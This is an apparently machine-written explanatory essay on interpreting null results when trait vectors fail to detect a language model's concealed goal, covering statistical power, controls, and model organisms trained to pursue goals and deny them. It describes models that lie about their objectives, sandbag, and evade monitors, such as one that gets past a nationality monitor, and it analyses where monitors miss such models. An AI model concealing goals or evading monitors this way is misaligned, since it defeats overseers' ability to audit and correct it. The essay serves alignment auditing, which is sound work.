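# Interpreting a null result when trait vectors miss a model's concealed goal

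## Trait vectors, hidden-objective models and the null result

An alignment audit investigates whether a language model pursues objectives that its developers did not intend. Auditors can question the model, search its training data or examine its internal computation. Trait vectors are one of the newer tools for examining that computation. A trait vector is a direction in a model's activations that separates responses showing a character trait, such as malice or flattery, from responses that do not. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of the paper in which Chen and colleagues introduced the method, calls them "persona vectors" and recommends them for tracking changes in a model's personality during training or in conversation.

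A null result from trait vectors is hard to interpret. Suppose developers train a model to seek high scores from the automatic grader used in its training, even at the user's expense, and never to admit this. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model of this sort. It adds chocolate to a sushi recipe because it has learned that graders reward chocolate, and it explains the choice with a vague remark about depth of flavour. Its answers are polite. Now suppose an auditor measures such a model along the trait vectors for "evil", "sycophancy" and "hallucination", and the readings are indistinguishable from those of a model without the hidden goal. The developers know the goal is there because they trained the model to have it, so they can't take this null result as good news, as they might normally be tempted to.

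### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token, the network passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer uses the list to compute an update, which it adds to the list. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and the numbers at one layer and one token are the activations. A list of $d$ numbers is also a point in $d$-dimensional space, where $d$ is typically several thousand, so we can measure distances and directions between activations.

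The working assumption behind trait vectors is that some properties of the text a model is about to write correspond to directions in this space. The best causal evidence for this comes from steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of a vector to the residual stream while the model is writing and observes how the output changes. When Anthropic steered a model with the "evil" vector, the model began to talk about unethical acts. With the "sycophancy" vector it flattered the user, and with the "hallucination" vector it made things up.

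A persona is the character that a language model presents in a conversation, by default a helpful Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. Between 4 and 19 dimensions were enough to capture 70% of the variation among the roles, and the default Assistant lay close to one end of the main dimension. But on ordinary Assistant replies, the persona dimensions accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably has to do with the content and syntax of the reply, but a hidden goal could in principle be represented there too.

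### Extracting a trait vector

Chen and colleagues automated the extraction so that it needs only a trait's name and a plain-language description. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reuses their method and gives most of its details.

1. The researcher describes the trait. A sycophantic response, for example, puts pleasing the user first, through excessive agreement and praise, even at the cost of accuracy. A hallucinating response invents facts to appear knowledgeable when the model is uncertain.
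2. A language model writes pairs of contrasting system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait. The other discourages it, or just asks for ordinary helpfulness.
3. The pipeline also needs questions that give the trait a chance to show. For "evil", Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, ask what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. For "hallucination", a suitable question concerns the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which does not exist.
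4. The model under study answers every question under both kinds of prompt. Chen and colleagues collected ten responses for each combination, according to *Identifying persona vectors allows AI model builders to edit out sycophancy*, a news article on the method.
5. A second language model acts as judge and scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. *Estimating Tail Risks* keeps a response to a trait-encouraging prompt only if it scores at least 50 for the trait, keeps a response to the other prompt only if it scores below 50, and drops anything with a coherence score under 50.
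6. The researcher averages the residual stream over the tokens of each remaining response, averages again over each of the two sets, and subtracts one average from the other.

In a condensed form of the formula that Zeng and colleagues give, the vector for trait $t$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_{t,\ell} = \mu^{\text{with}}_{t,\ell} - \mu^{\text{without}}_{t,\ell}.$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ averaged over the tokens of one response $x$, and the two $\mu$ terms are the means of $h_\ell(x)$ over the responses with the trait and those without it.

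This gives one vector per layer, and researchers have to choose among them. They commonly choose the layer where steering raises the judged trait most. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Zeng and colleagues most often chose layer 20. Other researchers take a layer near the middle of the network.

The standard extraction method works only if the model will produce the trait on request. Zeng and colleagues could not use it to extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused whenever the word appeared in the system prompt, leaving no positive examples. They instead used a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the same model. An auditor who cannot extract a vector has no measurement, which is different from a null result.

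### Projection and projection shift

To take a reading, the auditor lets the model answer a question, averages the activations over the response, and computes how far that average extends in the direction of the trait vector:

$$p_t(x) = \frac{\langle h_\ell(x),\, v_{t,\ell}\rangle}{\lVert v_{t,\ell}\rVert}.$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product and the denominator is the length of the vector. Conventions differ. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) leaves out the division by length. *Neural Transparency* (2025) keeps it, but takes the reading at the last token of the system prompt, before the model has written anything, and the resulting scores still have quite different scales from one trait to the next. A raw projection therefore means little by itself. The auditor needs a reference model, usually the same model before the training under suspicion, and the quantity of interest is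 the projection shift, the change in mean projection between the two:

$$\Delta p_t = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\Big[\,p_t\big(x_q^{\text{audited}}\big) - p_t\big(x_q^{\text{reference}}\big)\Big],$$

with $Q$ the set of questions and $x_q$ a model's response to question $q$. A trait monitor is a detector built on these quantities: it projects activations onto a set of trait vectors and flags unusual values.

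Fine-tuning can change a model's activations without changing their projection onto a trait vector. Suppose activations consist of two numbers and the trait vector is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. If the reference model's average activation is $(10, 5)$, its projection is $(30 + 20)/5 = 10$. Fine-tuning that moves the average to $(13, 9)$ raises the projection to 15. Fine-tuning that moves it the same distance to $(14, 2)$ leaves the projection at exactly 10. Real models have thousands of dimensions and a monitor might use eight vectors, so activations can change in many ways that don't affect any of the eight projections.

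In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) put 50 neutral questions to each fine-tuned model with no system prompt and projected the answers onto eight vectors. They expressed the shift from the base model in standard deviations, with confidence intervals from resampling the questions. Neutral questions are a natural choice for detecting a general change of character, but they may miss a goal that affects only some conversations.

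A shift is meaningful only if the same direction has the same meaning in both models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that directions keep their meaning, since vectors taken from early checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B still steered the finished, instruction-trained version. But OLMo went through ordinary training, so the result may not apply to a model trained to hide a goal.

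### What the vectors predict

Chen and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, focusing on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. To test monitoring in conversation, they wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured the projection onto the trait vector before the response began. High projections preceded responses that showed the trait, so the projection can predict the trait before the model responds.

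Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets designed to bring out the traits. One dataset contained wrong answers to school mathematics problems, and models trained on it showed all three traits, including evil. Across the fine-tuned models, the projection shift correlated with how much of the trait the judge found in the output. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe the reported correlation as strong. Before training, Chen and colleagues also estimated how far a dataset's responses lay from the model's own responses along a trait direction. This projection difference predicted which datasets would induce which traits. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations, training on the samples with the highest projection difference produced more of the trait than training on random samples, even after a language model had filtered out the samples that openly displayed the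 trait.

These results give an auditor good reason to take a large projection shift seriously. But the correlations are between the projection and the trait that the model *expresses*, as scored by a judge reading its output. Even if the correlation were perfect, a hidden-objective model whose answers seemed no more evil or flattering than usual to the judge would get a normal reading, and the monitor would be working correctly. The original experiments did not test whether the projection follows a goal that the output does not reveal.

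Later work also shows the vectors responding to something related to misbehaviour without measuring the misbehaviour itself. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught a model the same false facts in two ways, using either data generated under an instruction to assert the falsehood or data describing a world where it was true. The first kind produced more misaligned behaviour on 11 of 12 facts, but both kinds projected higher than matched true data on the hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness vectors, by about the same amount. This evidence is indirect here because the models had no concealed goal and this particular comparison was of training data.

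### How a model comes to have a hidden objective

A hidden-objective model is a model that researchers train to pursue a goal and to deny it when asked, so that they can test audits on it. It is a kind of model organism, the field's term for a model built to have a known defect. Because the researchers already know the goal, they can tell that an audit has failed if it finds nothing.

Models with hidden goals are usually built in two stages. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a version of this method that follows *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with implanted behaviours. The first stage installs the behaviour through ordinary fine-tuning on documents written by another model. The second stage, concealment training, teaches the model not to reveal its hidden goal when questioned. Researchers need the second stage because models tend to reveal the goal after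 the first. Anthropic's score-seeking model, for example, readily revealed its goal until its developers trained it not to. Such a model is trivial to detect and a poor stand-in for one that conceals its goal, which is the case that worries people.

A cooperative persona can survive this training because little in it would remove the persona. The installation stage changes what the model does in goal-active contexts, meaning inputs on which the hidden goal affects its behaviour. On other inputs, the old Assistant replies may already satisfy the training objective. Concealment training then reinforces calm, unremarkable denials, which are very Assistant-like. Some goals also favour cooperation. For example, a model whose hidden goal is to get high scores from a grader will usually score better if it is polite and useful. A goal also need not apply equally to every character the model can play.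 When Anthropic had its model write both sides of a conversation, the "user" it produced kept the goal secret less reliably than the Assistant did.

The text of a model's denial carries almost no information about whether the denial is true. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two model organisms that both deny having the same goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. A lie probe, which is a classifier trained on activations to recognise statements the model believes to be false, still separated them with an AUC of 99.5% (the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest denial). *Telling FIBS* contrasts this result with an earlier study that found probes ineffective in the same setting. A lie probe is not a trait vector, so the result is only indirect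 evidence here. But it shows that activations can differ when the text doesn't reveal the difference, so a null result from a trait monitor doesn't necessarily mean that the activations contain no sign of the goal.

### The inference and the premise it needs

When a model shows no raised projection on any measured trait, concluding that it has no bad goal requires assuming that a bad goal would raise at least one of those projections. The conclusion follows if the assumption is true, so all the doubt is about the assumption, which amounts to claiming that bad goals work through character traits.

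Most of the support for the premise comes from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. A plausible explanation is that training on one bad habit alters the character from which all the model's habits come. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) makes the strong claim that persona vectors are "gateway features" that determine which part of a model's repertoire is active. It notes that in steering experiments, adding activation along a misaligned persona direction induces the misbehaviour, while subtracting it suppresses the misbehaviour. The persona selection model, which holds that training selects and refines one Assistant from the many characters learned earlier, also supports the premise.

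In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on either responses written in an evil character or merely incorrect advice. The evil-character data produced much more misalignment than the incorrect advice, which produced almost none by their fairly strict measure. They claim that character can account for a substantial subset of failures, but not that it is the only thing underlying misalignment.

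That qualification matters a lot for audits, because the evidence for the premise comes mainly from models whose misbehaviour was broad and easy to see. A hidden-objective model misbehaves narrowly and has been trained not to disclose it, so it differs greatly from the models that best support the premise. The trait definitions don't obviously cover its behaviour either. Seeking a grader's approval is not quite the same as flattering the user, and denying a known goal is different from inventing facts when uncertain.

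If the null result and the concealed goal are both real, there are three main possible explanations. First, the goal may be a learned policy, meaning a trained mapping from situations to actions that need not involve any general character trait, or it may be a piece of knowledge that the model acts on. Second, training may have changed something trait-like, but along directions that the monitor does not measure (a direction mismatch). Third, concealment training may have suppressed a signal that would otherwise have been there. More than one explanation could hold for the same model.

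It is hard to choose among these explanations because no published study seems to have run the standard trait vectors on hidden-objective models and reported this null in full, although a developer's system card may contain a relevant measurement. Zeng and colleagues applied vectors for 53 traits to two ordinary models. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) derived directions from deceptive and sycophantic personas and found that they transferred to some extent to ten unfamiliar datasets, none of which involved a model with a hidden objective. Anthropic's score-seeking model rated its own sycophancy 8.5 out of 10 when asked. This hints that a sycophancy vector might have detected something, but a self-rating does not measure the model's activations.

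Another experiment by Su and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They fine-tuned models on 500 malicious responses to prompts containing a trigger phrase and 500 benign responses to the same prompts without it. The judged trait stayed near its baseline without the trigger and rose sharply with it, so a model can look normal on every input an auditor happens to try. However, the trigger in these models released a trait, so an auditor who found the phrase could expect an "evil" vector to have something to detect. A concealed goal might give the vector nothing to detect, even in the right context.

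## Testing whether the monitor could have detected the goal

A normal reading from a trait monitor can mean that the projection hasn't moved, or that it moved by less than the test could resolve. The usual significance test doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures only how surprising the data would be if there were no shift. A non-significant result means only that this test, on these prompts, didn't find a shift, and a test on twenty prompts will miss most shifts. So before asking why a concealed goal didn't move the projection, the auditor should work out how large a shift could have gone unnoticed.

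### The smallest detectable shift

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true shift that a test would find with some chosen probability, usually 80%. That probability is the test's power. Suppose each model answers $n$ prompts, and we measure projections in standard deviations of the reference model's projections across prompts. Then

$$\text{MDE} = (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})\sqrt{2/n},$$

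where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate the auditor accepts, $1-\beta$ is the power, and $z_q$ is the point below which a fraction $q$ of the standard normal distribution lies. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the bracket is $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80$. With 50 prompts per model, the number of neutral questions that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used, the smallest detectable shift is 0.56 standard deviations.

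The auditor can detect a smaller shift by giving both models the same prompts and testing the difference on each one. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks, uses this paired test to compare models. The standard deviation of the per-prompt difference then replaces $\sqrt{2}$ in the calculation. If the two models' projections correlate at 0.8 across prompts, 50 prompts can detect a shift of 0.25.

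Monitoring many traits makes each test weaker. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which tests models for biases they don't mention, typically examines 30 to 190 concepts per model and divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of concepts (a Bonferroni correction). This is sensible when the concern is false alarms, but in an audit that reports a null, it makes it easier to miss something. Going from one trait vector to eight raises the required number of prompts by about 60%.

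### Dilution across prompts and tokens

Hidden goals often affect only some conversations. Hollinsworth and colleagues worked with several models that have such goals, which the UK AI Security Institute published. One answers mathematics questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish. Another invents references when asked about AI safety, and a third gives uncritical praise if the user seems to be a researcher at Anthropic. A general-purpose set of questions might contain very few prompts that trigger any of these behaviors.

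Suppose a goal is active on 2% of the auditor's prompts, and on those prompts it raises a trait projection by 2 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but the average shift is only $0.02 \times 2 = 0.04$. An unpaired test with 80% power at the 5% level then needs

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.80}{0.04}\right)^2 \approx 9{,}800$$

prompts per model. If every prompt is goal-active, the average shift is 2 and the formula gives about 4. (The normal approximation is too generous for such a small sample. Six is more realistic.) With 50 random prompts, there is a 36% chance that not one of them is goal-active, in which case no analysis of the activations can help.

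The average is also a poor statistic for a rare effect. The auditor could instead count the responses that project more than 2.5 standard deviations above the reference mean. If projections are normally distributed, 0.6% of the reference model's responses exceed that threshold, compared with 1.2% of the audited model's. The auditor would need about 3,900 prompts per model to tell those rates apart. Real projections may have heavier tails, so the auditor should check the threshold against the reference model's responses.

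The projection for a single response is an average over tokens, so the same arithmetic applies. If the sushi recipe with chocolate runs to 400 tokens and 20 of them concern the chocolate, a rise of 2 standard deviations on those 20 tokens raises the response's average by 0.1. Detecting that takes about 1,600 prompts per model even if all of them are goal-active. If only 2% are, the average shift falls to 0.002 and detecting it takes 3.9 million.

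Auditors can avoid much of this by keeping the projection for every token and examining peaks or short passages. They have to do the same for the reference model, since the highest of 400 noisy values will be high in any model. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that position matters. The researchers split models' advice into quarters and found that projections related to pushing back against the user were generally higher early in the response, while those for optimism were higher later. They also averaged over at most the first 1,024 tokens of a response. That is enough for advice, but an auditor who used the same limit for long agentic transcripts could cut off the part where the goal matters.

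### Equivalence testing

A minimum detectable effect describes the test before the data are collected. Once the data are in, an equivalence test is the right way to determine which shifts they rule out. The auditor chooses a margin $\delta$, starts from the hypothesis that the true shift is at least $\delta$ in either direction, and tries to reject it. This takes two one-sided tests, one against a shift of $+\delta$ or more and one against a shift of $-\delta$ or less. If both hypotheses are rejected, the auditor concludes that the shift lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

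Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used the method to defend a null result on a different question, whether open models can tell that someone has altered their activations. The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

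$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_+ = s_-).$$

AUROC, the same quantity as the AUC quoted earlier for lie probes, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Over 11,216 paired trials, the models' reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007. Ferrara called this non-significant and also bounded the advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

That bound is the tightest margin the data support. For a projection shift the corresponding quantity is

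$$\delta^{*} = |\hat{d}| + z_{1-\alpha}\,\text{SE},$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the observed shift and SE its standard error. Suppose an auditor uses 200 prompts per model and observes a shift of 0.03. The standard error is 0.1, so at the 5% level $\delta^{*}$ is about 0.19. This sounds like a respectable null. But if the goal is active on 2% of prompts, an average shift of 0.19 allows a shift of nearly 10 standard deviations on the prompts that matter. The auditor should report the bound together with this conversion, for several plausible rates of activation.

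Ruling out an average shift of 0.04 takes more data than detecting one. An equivalence test with 80% power needs about 10,700 prompts per model when the true shift is zero. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. It calls a claim "underpowered for its own assertion" if the sample is smaller than the equivalence test requires. The evaluation then doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. I suspect many reports that trait vectors showed no shift are underpowered in the same way.

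Auditors who use a fixed margin should choose it before seeing the results. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in tool-using models, a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 percentage points after the researchers had seen the main results. All five comparisons fell within it, but the study still presents the analysis as exploratory. Reporting $\delta^{*}$ avoids the need to choose a margin, though someone still has to decide whether the bound is small enough to be reassuring.

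Large samples create the opposite problem, because even trivial differences can be statistically significant. In *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, four models showed statistically detectable differences between the languages, but none exceeded 4.8 percentage points, well within the margin of 10. With ten thousand prompts, an auditor will probably also find statistically significant projection shifts after harmless fine-tuning.

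### Choosing the reference model and the prompts

The model before the suspect training is an adequate reference but not an ideal one, because any fine-tuning can move the projections a little. A better reference is a model given the same training without the hidden goal, so that the goal is the only intended difference. Researchers who build hidden-objective models can usually make one. Auditors of a real model often can't, but they can fine-tune the earlier model on several harmless datasets and measure how far its projections normally move. If harmless training typically moves a projection by 0.3 standard deviations, an auditor can't distinguish a shift of 0.04 caused by a goal from that variation, however many prompts they use.

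It also matters which model reads the text. Write $p_M(x, y)$ for the projection when model $M$ processes response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $0$ for the reference model and $\theta$ for the audited one. Following a decomposition that Kumar and colleagues use, we can split the shift on one prompt into two parts:

$$p_\theta(x,y_\theta) - p_0(x,y_0) = \big[p_0(x,y_\theta) - p_0(x,y_0)\big] + \big[p_\theta(x,y_\theta) - p_0(x,y_\theta)\big].$$

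Only the text changes in the first bracket, and only the weights change in the second. An auditor who runs the audited model's transcripts through the reference model measures only the first. This is convenient, but it can't reveal anything that isn't in the text, and concealment training is meant to make the text look ordinary.

The difference can be large. Kumar and colleagues trained models to give better advice, and measured one model's shift along the Assistant Axis, the main persona dimension that Lu and colleagues identified. The shift was only about 0.06 standard deviations when they ran the model's replies through the original model, but about 0.63 when they compared the two models' activations on those same replies. Only the smaller shift would pass for a null. The larger one is harder to interpret, though, because training can change what a direction means as well as how far activations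 lie along it.

Both models should answer the same prompts under the same system prompt and sampling settings. The auditor needs both neutral questions and prompts on which the goal would plausibly matter. An auditor who doesn't know the goal has to spread the prompts over many domains and analyse each domain separately.

Analyzing each domain separately can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. Suppose there are 50 domains and the goal is active throughout one of them, again with an effect of 2 standard deviations. Even after correcting for 50 tests, about a dozen prompts per domain are enough, or 600 in total. Pooling all the prompts into one average would require 9,800. Separate analysis only works, however, if the 50 domains include the one where the goal is active.

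### Positive controls

A positive control is a case where the signal is known to be present. The simplest one for a trait monitor is to instruct the audited model to show the trait and check that the projection rises. The auditor could use the graded system prompts from Anthropic's monitoring tests, but should run them on the audited model itself, because a vector that worked before the suspect training may not work after it.

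The instruction itself can affect the projection. For example, a system prompt about malice might shift the "evil" projection whether or not the response is malicious. To check for this, the auditor can generate responses with the instruction, then remove it and run the model on the same responses again. If the projection is still high, it comes from the responses.

Steering is a useful test of whether a direction can cause a trait. When Zeng and colleagues added an "evil" vector from a fine-tuned variant of gpt-oss-20b to the original model, the judged trait score rose to as much as 61.6 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 44.4 across responses. But a monitor relies on the converse, that the trait moves the projection, and the auditor has to test that separately.

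Most positive controls are also much stronger than the effect an auditor is looking for. Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report changes to its own activations, and the measurement pipeline correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. This is good evidence that the pipeline wasn't broken, but it doesn't show that the pipeline would have detected a weak ability. Instructing a model to be as evil as possible has the same limitation as a positive control.

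A more informative control is to plant a known signal at a realistic rate. The auditor adds a mild trait-encouraging instruction to 2% of a set of neutral prompts, then runs the whole monitoring procedure, including the averaging and significance test. Repeating this with different prompts shows how often the monitor flags the planted trait. If it does so in only 10% of runs, a null result on the real model is very weak evidence that the model has no concealed goal.

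### Random and shuffled directions

A positive control can succeed for the wrong reason, because an unusual system prompt changes activations in many ways and perhaps almost any direction would show the change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* includes two controls for the equivalent problem in steering. One replaces the trait vector with a random direction of the same length. The other flips each "trait" or "no trait" label on the responses used to build the vector with probability one half, then recomputes the difference of means. Across four traits and five training checkpoints, with three random seeds per control, the control vectors had effects near zero, and the real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large. For sycophancy, the control vectors mostly lowered the judged score, while the real vector raised it by up to 42.5 points.

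Those figures are for steering and may not carry over to projections. The auditor can run the same comparison for projections by computing the shift along a few hundred random and shuffled directions, first for the positive control and then for the suspect model. In the positive control, the shift along the real vector should fall well outside the range of the others.

Random directions are a weaker comparison than shuffled vectors. If fine-tuning moves the mean activation by a distance $L$ in $d$ dimensions, the projection of that movement onto a random direction is typically about $L/\sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 dimensions this is $L/64$, so a real vector can have a larger projection than random ones without being specific to its trait. Shuffled vectors are a harder test of projections because they come from the same responses as the real vector. Ferrara makes a related criticism of random controls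 for interventions. A random direction mostly misses the features the model uses, so it does less damage than a meaningful direction of the same length. Ferrara therefore matches the two by downstream effect. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their survey of 53 traits has neither random nor shuffled controls, which limits what it can show about any one vector.

### Sensitivity differs by trait

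An auditor who validates the "evil" vector has learned little about the other trait vectors. Kumar and colleagues pooled replies from several models and measured how well trait projections separated replies with a given property from those without it. The "impolite" direction separated replies that a language-model judge considered contemptuous from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98. The "sycophantic" direction, reversed, separated replies that clearly pushed back against the user from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.57.

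If we assume normal distributions with equal spread, these figures correspond to separations of about 2.9 and 0.25 standard deviations. The table shows what these separations imply.

| | "Impolite" for contempt | "Sycophantic", reversed, for pushback |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Separation in standard deviations | 2.9 | 0.25 |
| Share of positive replies flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate | 72% | 2% |
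| Prompts per model needed if 2% show the property | about 4,700 | about 630,000 |

Only the AUROC values are measurements, and Kumar and colleagues describe these associations as exploratory. Still, the gap is so wide that sensitivity should be estimated separately for each vector, not for "trait vectors" as a group.

The sycophancy vector probably scored low because the target was pushing back, which is related to sycophancy but not simply its opposite. When Kumar and colleagues steered a model away from sycophancy, it pushed back in only 20% of the replies where it should have, up from 16%. The low score therefore probably doesn't mean that the vector is a bad measure of sycophancy itself. An auditor looking for a hidden goal usually has the same problem, because the available vectors are for named traits and the goal at best resembles one of them.

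Some of the traits that sound most relevant to hidden goals may be hard to validate. Zeng and colleagues' inventory includes nine traits for agents, among them "goal-oriented", "opportunistic" and "autonomous". Both of their models already showed all nine strongly without steering, and steering at full strength raised the scores by an average of less than 4 points out of 100. Steering is a weak positive control when a trait's score has so little room to rise. Validating a trait in one model also doesn't validate it in another. Of 19 general traits, 16 responded to steering in Qwen3-8B, but only 7 did in gpt-oss-20b.

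If the monitor has enough prompts, the vectors respond to their traits in the audited model, false directions don't respond, and the equivalence bound is tight, the auditor can say that the model did not express those traits much more than the reference model on those prompts. The auditor still doesn't know the monitor's sensitivity to the *goal*, which is the probability that it flags a model with a concealed goal, because every control tested only whether the monitor could detect a trait. Even in simple settings, a model's traits may not match its choices. In the game experiments of *Persona Vectors in Games*, a language-model judge's trait ratings diverged from the model's strategic choices, particularly for forgiveness.

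## Testing whether the model holds the goal in the contexts measured

A working monitor will still give a normal reading if the model doesn't hold the goal in the conversations the auditor measures. This can happen in three ways, which may look the same in a transcript.

The model might have learned to answer "no" to questions about hidden goals without representing the goal or the fact that it is hiding one, since fine-tuning teaches a model to produce certain outputs after certain inputs. Alternatively, the model might believe its denial, either because training changed its behavior without giving it knowledge of the change, or because concealment training taught it that the denial is true. Or the model might hold the goal only under some condition, such as a particular kind of user, that was absent when the auditor measured it.

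How much this matters depends on the trait. A sincere or reflexive denial contains no dishonesty for a dishonesty vector to detect, but a sycophancy vector might still respond to habitual flattery. The reflex case also overlaps with the explanation that the goal is a learned policy, although a model can know about a learned policy and take steps to hide it.

### Telling lies from reflexes and sincere denials

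*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates the problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be misleading its owner on purpose, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to watch what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, that suggests a conditioned habit.

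The same kind of test works on models. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers fine-tuned to answer wrongly when the user's name is Alice. It is probably carrying out a trained response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything. An auditor could check by telling the model that Alice already has the correct answers. The wrong answers should continue as before if they are a trained response, but a model with the goal of misleading her would now have a reason to change its approach.

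Complicated behaviour can also be reflexive. In another of their examples, reinforcement learning rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing the disfavoured applicants more critically. Smith and colleagues would guess that this is a habit rather than the planned evasion it resembles, because the training was so narrow, but they say that being sure would take further investigation.

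Sincere denials need a different test. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts its own earlier statement may be honest both times. The auditor should look at tasks where the disputed fact matters but nobody asks about it. A lying model will tend to use the true fact in those tasks, while a model that sincerely believes its denial will tend to use the false version. If the denial is a reflex, it should have no effect on other tasks.

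### What earlier model organisms establish

Researchers rarely ran tests like these on the models they built for audits. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of open-weight models and found limited evidence that the models believe the opposite of what they say.

For three of the families, including AuditBench, the developers checked only that the models behave as intended. One set of models underperforms on tests, which is known as sandbagging, but its developers wrote that the models probably don't think of themselves as sandbagging. There is some evidence of belief for three other families, but a reflex could explain it. For example, one model gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data, but it may have learned which hints to give without representing the word.

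The best evidence in the survey was for models that silently assume the user is a man, or a woman, and deny knowing the user's gender. Their developers had tested them on new prompts where gender was relevant but not mentioned. But when Cooney and colleagues ran further tests, an earlier model that should have assumed the user was a woman assumed a man 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues rate the evidence for Anthropic's score-seeking model, whose weights are not public, among the strongest in the literature, because its goal extended to grader biases that its developers had held out.

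Developers often start from Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when it describes itself. With no hidden-goal training, it falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives and related training. It also confessed to four AuditBench behaviours that it doesn't have, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. A version of Llama trained to exploit grader biases said that it had a "hidden objective", that it had no "secret objective", and that it had a secret objective to take over the world. Answers this inconsistent are poor evidence of either lying or honesty. If a trait monitor shows nothing on such a model, the model may have no settled representation of its goal.

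### Thirteen models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models. In a step called belief verification, they looked for evidence, separate from the detector under test, that each model represents the goal it denies. There is one model for each combination of seven hidden behaviours and two base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, except for one combination where the model wouldn't lie consistently. Three of the behaviours were described earlier, namely getting English mathematics wrong, inventing citations and flattering Anthropic researchers. The other four are avoiding anything that might increase animal suffering, subtle self-promotion, assuming that the user is a man and assuming that the user is a woman.

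For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described it and told the model to reason openly about the behaviour before answering but to deny it when asked. A second language model wrote about 2,000 questions, including borderline cases where the behaviour should not appear. The base model answered these and some ordinary trivia questions under the system prompt, and a third model lightly edited the transcripts. The researchers then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the base model on the edited transcripts.

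The resulting models write the goal in their chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the visible answer. When someone asks one of the gender models whether it knows the user's gender, it writes in its chain of thought that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then replies that it has no information. The main check was a filter that discarded any response whose chain of thought didn't clearly show the belief.

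Cooney and colleagues acknowledge an obvious weakness in this filter. They trained the models on reasoning that mentions the goal, so the models might write such reasoning even if it doesn't reflect what they compute. To address this, they tested the models on questions unlike the training data, where the belief mattered but the question didn't ask about it. One asked for a French translation of a sentence like "I was very pleased with the trip", where the form of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models made the intended assumption in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions, which included a problem disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. Even a perfectly consistent model would score below 100%, because a good answer to these questions doesn't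 always require the belief.

I find these results fairly convincing evidence against a narrow reflex, but they don't rule out a broad one. A model with a general habit of writing as though the user were a woman would pass the translation test. Still, a habit that appears in every relevant task is hard to distinguish from a belief, and auditors may not need to distinguish them. A bigger limitation is that the tests on new questions covered only the gender and mathematics models, which are 6 of the 13. For the other 7, the evidence is a chain of thought that the model was trained to write.

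Cooney and colleagues also admit that belief verification is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only verify lies that are detectable in at least one setting. A model that concealed its goal everywhere, including in its reasoning, would fail the filter, even though auditors should worry about such a model most. The filter also favours detectors that read the chain of thought, which is partly why such a detector did best on these models.

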